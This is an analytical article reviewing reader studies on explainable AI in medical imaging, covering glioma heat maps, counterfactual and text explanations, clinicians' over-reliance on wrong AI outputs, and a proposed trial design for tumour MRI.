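The heat map for one correct prediction was rated 3.13, and the map for an apparently incorrect one was rated 6.65. This contrast suggests that a sensible map is no guide to a correct answer, but it depends on the second scan's label, which Jin and colleagues note may be wrong. The tumour has an irregular shape, a bright rim and what looks like a dead core, all of which suggest a glioblastoma. All 29 surgeons who read the scan called it a glioblastoma at every stage, and so did the AI, whose heat map highlighted the rim. The label could still be right, but it could also be an error in the dataset, or the biopsy could have sampled the wrong part of the tumour. When the researchers changed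 the label, their main conclusions stayed the same, but the AI would have been right on 23 scans and the high rating would belong to a correct prediction.

The other scans support a weaker version of the claim. The maps averaged 6.2 for the 22 correct predictions and 4.6 for the AI's two clear mistakes, so the ratings carry some information. However, the two lowest-rated maps both belong to correct predictions, and the next two belong to the mistakes. Rejecting the AI's answer for the four lowest-rated maps would have caught both mistakes but also rejected two correct answers. This rule also relies on averaging about 30 opinions. A single surgeon's rating is much less reliable, because the ratings of any one map had a standard deviation of between 2.4 and 3.0 points.

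The rating also partly measures whether the surgeon agreed with the AI. Most surgeons thought the glioblastoma rated 3.90 was a lower-grade tumour, so a map that supported the AI's answer would not have matched their judgement, however accurate it was. For the map rated 3.13, most surgeons agreed with the AI's grade, but the map highlighted areas outside the tumour. Either the network reached the right answer for a bad reason or SmoothGrad misrepresented the network's reasoning, and the surgeons had no way to tell which.

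Some surgeons relied on the maps anyway. One treated them as internal validation and would not accept even a correct prediction if the map highlighted the wrong areas. Another kept their own grade when the map highlighted features they had already considered, and often changed it when the map showed something they had missed. The second approach seems better because it prompts the surgeon to look at the scan again.

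All five surgeons interviewed said they found explanations most useful when they disagreed with the AI, and the survey answers show the same pattern. Only 17% asked for an explanation of the scan with the doubtful label, where everybody agreed. This limits how much any explanation can help with mistakes that the surgeon and the AI share.

The heat maps did not raise trust on average either. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when the surgeons saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they used it on the 25 scans. The ratings were more spread out by then, so some surgeons had probably gained confidence while others had lost it.

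### What the surgeons wanted to know

The surgeons' main complaint was that a heat map shows where to look but not what is there, a problem Jin and colleagues also describe in their guidelines. "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything," one surgeon said. The same surgeon asked why the map had marked a patch that might be dead tissue but not a larger dead area in the temporal lobe. Others asked why it highlighted regions without tumour, such as the ventricles and the tips of the temporal lobes.

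One neurosurgeon wanted the explanations to give the factors in radiologists' language: the pattern of enhancement, the shift of the brain's midline, the amount of swelling, and whether there was more than one tumour. Another wanted to know how close the prediction was to the threshold between the two grades. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that they also wanted words, preferring a marked box with a written report to the other explanations.

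A counterfactual could meet some of these requests. "Without the enhancing rim, the classifier would call this grade II or III" identifies a sign and its effect on the grade. To answer the dead-tissue question, researchers could replace each dead area in turn with tissue that looks like living tumour and rerun the classifier. They could do the same with the highlighted areas outside the tumour. If changing the ventricles changed the grade, the developers would have found a fault. If it didn't, the surgeon could ignore the highlight. The size of the smallest change that alters the grade would also roughly indicate how close the case was to the threshold, although a well-calibrated probability would do this more simply.

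Counterfactuals might also help surgeons catch mistakes. Suppose the AI labels a glioblastoma grade II or III, and the counterfactual shows that the AI would have labelled it a glioblastoma if the tumour had a bright rim around a dark centre. A surgeon who can already see such a rim on the original scan has good reason to overrule the AI. This won't always work, because the counterfactual may only thicken the existing rim, and the surgeon may then accept that the real one is too thin. An experiment could test this by counting how often surgeons reject the AI's wrong labels with and without the counterfactual.

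Counterfactuals cannot meet some other requests. One surgeon wanted to know whether the patients in the training data resembled the patient in question, which the developers would need to document. Heat maps may also be better at drawing attention to small second tumours that a reader focused on the large one might miss, which is what the surgeons liked most about them. A counterfactual search stops once the label flips, so it could change only the large tumour.

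### Conditions that limit the result

The surgeons always saw the heat map last, after they had graded the scan twice and decided whether to follow the AI, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this anchoring from the effect of the map itself. Heat maps could be more useful than the 0.8-point gain suggests. To find out, researchers could randomly assign scans to appear with either the AI's grade alone or the grade and the map together.

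The surgeons took part online and viewed the scans and maps as videos. The survey of 25 scans took 30 to 40 minutes, or about a minute and a half for each scan, its three grades and its map. The surgeons had no patient information beyond the MRI, and every scan showed a glioma, so they never had to consider another kind of tumour.

Of the 236 people the researchers contacted, 35 took part (15%), and none were radiologists. Two-thirds of those who described their attitude to AI were interested or excited, so the volunteers may have been more willing to follow it than neurosurgeons in general.

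The researchers also excluded anyone whose unaided accuracy was 55% or lower, to remove people who were guessing or lacked the expertise. This rule would exclude someone answering at random, but not someone who scored 72% by calling every tumour a glioblastoma. Three of the 29 surgeons who finished scored below 72% unaided. The rule may also have removed surgeons who were answering in earnest but read the scans poorly, and who had the most to gain from an AI.

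The AI's accuracy was probably inflated because its training and test scans came from the same public collection and had gone through the same processing. It might have made more mistakes on scans from a new hospital, and the surgeons would then have gained less from its grades. The study also included only three scans that the AI got wrong, one of them doubtful, so it provides little evidence on whether explanations help surgeons catch errors.

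### Later reader studies on tumour MRI

Newer studies of brain tumours have mostly collected opinions. For example, *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) had three radiologists score how much they trusted the predictions and how clear the explanations were. These scores can't show whether the explanations changed a diagnosis.

Larger experiments have studied prostate cancer. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt et al., 2025), 61 readers from 17 countries assessed scans with and without AI. Their AUC was 0.916 with AI and 0.882 without it, according to the review *Next-Generation Advances in Prostate Cancer Imaging and Artificial Intelligence Applications*. A smaller study of a commercial system, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), found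 no significant difference between six readers' AUCs with the system (0.87) and without it (0.86). As in the glioma study, the least experienced readers were the most likely to change their scores, with residents changing 19 and expert radiologists 7.

The first experiment in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) resembles the glioma study more closely. Radiologists diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's predictions and made final decisions. The AI also mapped suspected lesions in the cases it classified as positive. The map came with the prediction, so the design can't separate their effects. The two studies that compared results with and without AI have the same limitation.

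Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, tested explanations without showing the AI's answer. Ten radiologists looked for lesions on prostate MRI, with various heat maps and related explanations or with none. Performance improved by up to 20%, but the radiologists rated some of the methods poorly. Each radiologist saw only four scans with each method and five without any, so each comparison is between 40 readings and 50. The margin of error is close to 20 percentage points, and the best of several methods will tend to look good by luck. A heat map from an accurate detector also reveals part of the detector's answer, as the X-ray counterfactuals did in the study by Mertes and colleagues.

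Hamm and colleagues came closer to what the neurosurgeons had asked for. Their 2023 prostate model explains its classifications using the features that radiologists already score under PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for suspicious prostate lesions. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that when non-expert readers assessed lesions in the uncertain middle category, accuracy rose by 18%, sensitivity rose by 38%, and reading took 58 seconds less. Ud Din and colleagues contrast this with the poor ratings in Gulum and colleagues' study, and argue that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. They may be right, but the readers saw the model's classification as well as its reasons, so the classification could account for the whole improvement.

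*Explainable Anatomy-Guided AI for Prostate MRI* (2025) also uses counterfactuals, altering scans with a generator to move a classifier's prediction from low-risk to high-risk cancer. As the predicted risk rises, dark lesions become more obvious inside the gland, which fits how prostate cancer usually looks on T2 images. The researchers acknowledge that no expert radiologists evaluated these counterfactuals and leave that to future work.

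## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

The glioma study included too few AI mistakes to show whether explanations help clinicians catch them. Ud Din and colleagues cover far more ground. They looked for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI, and found 51. Most of these are small. The median study had ten evaluators, and the reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. (These add up to 52, so one study may appear twice.)

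The table shows the effects of explanations in the studies that measured each outcome directly. The remaining results were mixed or showed no effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting the AI's mistakes. Their results are much less favourable than the ratings of understanding and usefulness.

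The 68% of positive results for decisions is also weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because the reviewers accepted comparisons either with AI that gave no explanation or with no AI at all. A study can therefore count as positive even if all the benefit came from the AI's answer. The glioma study, where nearly all the gain came from the AI's grade, is one of their examples, although Ud Din and colleagues say elsewhere in the review that the explanation added nothing significant.

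The safety results also need careful interpretation. In one of the two negative studies, by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians used an AI that predicted whether patients needed hospital admission. Ud Din and colleagues report 86% compliance "even on deliberately misclassified cases", but elsewhere describe the same 86% as compliance with the AI's predictions across all explanation formats. The figure is alarming if it covers only the misclassified cases, but could be quite reasonable if it covers every case and the AI was usually right.

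The other negative study is easier to interpret. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer AI, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour. The more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest one.

### The five counterfactual studies in the review

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues list five studies that used counterfactuals, and they consider example-based explanations, which include counterfactuals, the most consistently positive. The study they rate as strongest is *GANterfactual*, in which 118 people predicted a classifier's output on chest X-rays using either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heat map. Mertes and colleagues state that all their hypotheses in that study concern people who are not experts in healthcare or AI. Yet the review counts all 118 participants, 110 of whom had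 no healthcare experience, among its 861 clinicians. It also lists the study among those that measured decisions, although the participants did not diagnose anyone.

The second study that directly measured decisions used a different kind of explanation. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for vertebral fractures on 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with heat maps for the opposing diagnoses but no recommendation from the AI. They report that accuracy rose by 0.24 overall and improved significantly among experienced readers on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced readers benefited less.

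These X-rays were not altered, so the maps are not counterfactuals in the sense used here. The result is still relevant, because the clinicians had to weigh two diagnoses against each other. But it can't show that the method reduces over-reliance, because the AI made no recommendations that clinicians could wrongly follow, and the study compared the clinicians' answers with their own first answers.

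The remaining three are *MiMICRI*, with its two heart specialists; InstructX2X, a method for editing medical images; and a dementia-detection framework by Singh and colleagues. The reviewers list InstructX2X among the studies that measured decisions, but they don't discuss its findings. They classify only the study by Cabitza and colleagues as testing safety directly. So the review contains no experiment in which an AI gave clinicians a wrong diagnosis together with a counterfactual for it.

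### Counterfactuals with wrong advice in stroke rehabilitation

The closest such experiment is about arm movements. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. The participants scored how far the movement got and whether the person compensated, for example by leaning the trunk. A neural network scored the same movements from joint positions recorded by a depth camera.

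Each participant used two versions of the system. Both showed the AI's score and a chart of the three measurements that most influenced it, identified with SHAP. One version also showed counterfactuals from DiCE, the library used in the childhood tumour study. For example, the score would drop from 2 (full movement) to 0 if the range of elbow flexion fell to 0.19 and another joint measurement fell to 0.65. The counterfactuals could change only the three measurements in the chart, within ranges from the patients' normal movements.

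With each version, participants scored eight videos alone and then again with the AI's output. The AI was right on three and wrong on five. When it was wrong, participants did worse with either version than they had alone. The therapists' F1 score fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 points with the chart plus counterfactuals. The laypeople's score fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points.

Lee and Chew summarise this as a 21% reduction in over-reliance. The 21% is actually the net rise in right decisions, 29 out of 136, which includes the cases where the AI was right. Splitting the cases gives a more useful picture:

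| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions when the AI was wrong | 35 | 50 |
| Fewer acceptances of the wrong output with counterfactuals | 11 (31%) | 28 (56%) |
| Decisions when the AI was right | 21 | 30 |
| Fewer acceptances of the right output with counterfactuals | 6 (29%) | 4 (13%) |

The therapists became more sceptical of the AI whether it was right or wrong. That helped here because the AI was wrong five times out of eight. If counterfactuals reduce acceptance of wrong outputs by a share $g$ and acceptance of right outputs by a share $l$, they increase the number of right decisions only when the AI's accuracy $p$ satisfies

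$$(1-p)\,g>p\,l,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{g}{g+l}$$

By this calculation, the therapists would reject more right answers than they would catch wrong ones if the AI were more than about 52% accurate. For laypeople, the limit is about 81%. The AI in the glioma study was 88% accurate, above both limits. These limits are very rough because they are based on few decisions, but they show how much the result depends on the AI being mostly wrong.

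The counts also don't fit well with the F1 scores. Counterfactuals reduced the loss in F1 by about 6 points for therapists and 4 for laypeople, far less than the differences of 31 and 56 percentage points in acceptance. One possible reason is that the videos differed between the two versions, so part of the gap existed before anyone saw an explanation. Another is that participants could reject the AI's wrong score but choose another wrong one. Participants did disagree with one another more after seeing the counterfactuals for wrong outputs.

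Decisions also took longer with counterfactuals, at 75 seconds on average instead of 57. Participants trusted the system less with counterfactuals, at 45 out of 100 instead of 74. Lee and Chew consider the lower trust better calibrated, since the AI was right in only 37.5% of the selected cases. But in its ordinary tests the network had F1 scores of 0.93 for range of movement and 0.79 for compensation, so therapists who learned to trust it at 45 out of 100 would probably have been too sceptical in practice.

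This experiment's task and participants differ greatly from those in tumour MRI. A therapist can see in the video whether an elbow bends, but a radiologist can't directly see a FLAIR value of 648. An explanation that clinicians can't compare with the image would probably help them less.

### Generated chest X-rays for teaching

Counterfactual images could also be used to train clinicians before they work with an AI. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 medical students and 16 doctors online. A causal generative model altered each patient's X-ray to show healthy lungs, pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Accuracy was the average closeness to the correct end, so always choosing the middle would score 50%.

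In the first half of the diagnostic task, which contained 18 X-rays, accuracy was 61.9%. It was 1.1 points higher in the second half, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). This is weak evidence for or against a teaching effect, because between the halves the participants learned only that the remaining images would include generated ones. The exercise with counterfactuals came afterwards, and no further diagnostic test followed it.

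In that exercise, participants saw a real X-ray and two altered versions of it, and had to pick the one that showed a named condition. Their accuracy was 67.0%. In the diagnostic task, they did significantly worse on generated images than on real ones. The generated signs may have been less clear, which would be a problem for an explanation as well as for a lesson. No AI gave advice in this study, so it can't show whether practising with counterfactuals would make clinicians better at spotting an AI's mistakes.

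### Explanations in clinical terms

Explanations that use the vocabulary of a specialty have a better record. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained an AI to name the established signs of melanoma and mark where they are. The balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanations as well (p = 0.013).

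Each dermatologist read 16 images, so the 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per person. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and did not change for 22. The dermatologists saw the same images again in the second phase, always with the explanations, so some of the gain could come from a second look. The main result doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

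Prototype explanations, which compare parts of an image with typical examples, seem closer to counterfactuals because they also show the clinician another image. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that only 26 of 101 core papers give explicit explanations of this kind, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. A reader study with unfaithful prototypes would measure how clinicians respond to a plausible picture that doesn't reflect how the classifier reached its decision.

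### Persuasive text

Written explanations are the clearest example of how an explanation can do harm. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 laypeople decided whether skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's twelve images. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a text written by a language model.

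| Change in laypeople's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every addition made people follow the AI more, in both columns. Text still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same figures would put text behind the prediction alone. Anyone judging only by overall accuracy would therefore have chosen the explanation that misled people most.

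Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an accuracy gain of 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with text, but the difference was not significant. Wrong text didn't mislead the physicians in the same way. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better with the text, so it may have had some value that accuracy doesn't measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its answer before forming their own.

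Clinicians are not always so resistant. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged whether an AI was right about a finding on each of 80 chest X-rays. The AI was right on 70% of them. When it was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a text explanation alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They still liked the text explanations best.

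Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, an AI might mistake one lung disease for another and correctly describe a shadow that occurs in both. When the AI was wrong but its text explanation was mostly correct, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. A counterfactual that passes every check of validity and realism could mislead clinicians in the same way.

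Heat maps don't seem to protect radiologists much either. In a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues describe in their review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left the experiment out of their 51 studies because people had designed the explanations by hand. That is an advantage here, because the failure can't be due to an algorithm that drew a bad map.

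### Considering the alternative or being persuaded

A counterfactual could help a clinician by making them consider another diagnosis. Suppose an AI labels a medulloblastoma as an ependymoma, and the counterfactual shows that the label would have been medulloblastoma if water moved less freely in the tumour. A radiologist who rechecks the ADC map may find that the ADC is already low for an ependymoma and reject the label.

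The same counterfactual could also make the wrong answer look reasoned. Water movement is one of the things radiologists consider in these tumours, so a reader may conclude that the AI uses sensible evidence and has probably weighed it correctly. The text explanations produced this kind of mistake.

There is some evidence that explanations can help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's answer. It found that showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20%. The benefit shrank when they appeared every time, and in one setting high-trust users then did worse than with no counter-explanations. This is probably because people stop reading something they always see, and a counterfactual attached to every scan would face the same problem.

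The strongest evidence against it comes from an experiment with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All four groups diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from the language model GPT-4, as either a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning.

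Showing radiologists a list of possible diagnoses was not enough to make them critical of the model. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for those shown a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, while the list improved it by only 2.5 points, which was not significant.

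These figures have a weakness, because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. Its top diagnosis was right in 65% of cases with the list and 80% with the step-by-step reasoning. If radiologists also tend to make the extra mistakes, they would have matched the model without being influenced by it. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A ranked list also differs from a counterfactual because it gives reasons for each diagnosis but doesn't show what would alter the ranking.

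Two studies outside medicine compare counterfactuals with other explanation formats or with no explanation. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants read either a counterfactual explanation (a drinker would have been over the alcohol limit on an empty stomach) or a causal one (he was under the limit because his stomach was full). When the AI was correct, participants found the counterfactuals more helpful, and in one of the two experiments with a correct AI they were also more accurate with counterfactuals. In the two experiments with an incorrect AI, the formats did equally well on helpfulness and accuracy.

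In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied more on the AI when they saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values than when they saw no explanation. Counterfactuals that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from the participants. Relying more on the AI is only an improvement when the AI is right, so these results don't show that counterfactuals help people notice its mistakes.

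### A trial for tumour MRI

An experiment could distinguish these accounts by measuring how often readers reject the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. The figures below are invented to show what each account predicts for a choice between two tumour types.

| Effect of the counterfactual | Rejects wrong answers | Rejects right answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 88% of the time |
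|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI's answer alone) | 50% | 10% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Readers consider the alternative | 65% | 10% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| The answer looks reasoned | 30% | 5% | 75.5% | 87.2% |
| Readers become sceptical of everything | 65% | 20% | 75.5% | 78.2% |

When an AI is right 88% of the time, an explanation that persuades clinicians to agree with it can produce the same overall accuracy as one that helps them think carefully. A trial therefore needs to include many cases the AI gets wrong and report clinicians' accuracy separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

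Distinguishing medulloblastoma from ependymoma would be a good test because radiologists often confuse them, tissue samples can confirm the diagnosis, and published signs exist for both. The trial would use an image classifier whose counterfactuals have passed the checks described earlier, including the one in which radiologists name what changed. Readers would first diagnose each scan without AI. They would then see the AI's answer and explanation together and give a final diagnosis. The two would be shown together because showing the explanation last made the glioma result hard to interpret.

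| Condition | What the reader sees with the AI's answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The classifier's probability | The effect of the AI without an explanation |
| Reminder | A sentence that names the other tumour and asks the reader to check for its signs | Whether a prompt is enough |
| Counterfactual | The altered scan, with the main change named | The effect of the real explanation |
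| Mock counterfactual | An equally realistic altered scan, generated for a copy of the classifier with scrambled weights | Whether any convincing picture has the same effect |

If the real counterfactual helps readers reject more wrong answers than the reminder or the mock does, its information about the classifier is useful. If all three work equally well, hospitals could use the reminder sentence and skip the image generator. If the real and mock counterfactuals both make readers accept more wrong answers than the classifier's answer alone does, the pictures are persuading them. The researchers would have to tell readers afterwards that some explanations were mock.

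The wrong labels shown to clinicians should be the classifier's own mistakes. If researchers instead displayed the opposite label on some scans, they would have no real counterfactual to show. For example, if the classifier labels a scan medulloblastoma and researchers display ependymoma, the counterfactual would have to show what change to the scan would produce the label medulloblastoma, but the classifier already gives that label. A classifier with 85% accuracy would make 24 mistakes in about 160 children who were not in its training data. Finding that many children would take several hospitals, as in the study by Han and colleagues, which had 295 children.

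The 24 wrongly classified scans and 56 correctly classified ones would make a set of 80. The AI would be right on 70% of them, the same rate as in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, and readers should know this rate before they start. Each reader would see 20 scans in each of the four conditions, 14 classified correctly and 6 wrongly. Four groups of readers would see the same scans under different conditions, so that every scan appears in all four conditions and nobody sees a scan twice.

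Sixty readers, with both specialists and trainees in each group, would produce 360 readings of wrong answers per condition. If the true rejection rates were 50% and 65%, and correlation between readings by the same reader or of the same scan doubled the variance, the trial would have about an 83% chance of detecting the difference. This calculation is rough and should be redone with data from a pilot study. Recruiting 60 readers is feasible, since the prostate MRI study had 61 readers and the language-model study had 101 radiologists.

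The main analysis could use a simplified version of the model that Kayser and colleagues used:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{reject})}{1-P(\text{reject})}=\beta_k+\gamma_k W+u_{\text{reader}}+v_{\text{scan}}$$

$W$ is 1 when the AI is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $k$ is the condition. The term $u$ allows for some readers being stricter, and $v$ for some scans being harder. A higher $\beta_k$ means readers reject more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, as the therapists did. A higher $\gamma_k$ means they are better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. The main outcome, fixed in advance, should be the difference in $\gamma_k$ between the counterfactual and answer-only conditions.

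Other outcomes would help to explain the result:

- How often readers abandon a correct first diagnosis after seeing the AI, and how often they correct a wrong one.
- Their confidence in final answers that are wrong, which rose among laypeople in the skin study.
- The time per scan, which rose by about a third with counterfactuals in the stroke study.
- The sign each reader names as the reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's answer.

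Before the trial, a separate panel of neuroradiologists should also mark the cases the AI got wrong in which the original scan already shows the sign that the counterfactual adds. If counterfactuals work by prompting readers to recheck the scan, most of the benefit should occur in these cases. In the AI's other errors, the counterfactual may only confirm that the sign is missing, and readers may trust the mistake more.

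A good result would still need testing in a hospital. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department deployment in which Carlile and colleagues gave 45 physicians AI predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but according to the reviewers the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another deployment, Liu and colleagues used an AI to grade narrowed neck arteries at three centres, and it improved diagnosis. Radiologists under time pressure may not open the counterfactual scan, so a hospital test should also record how often they do.
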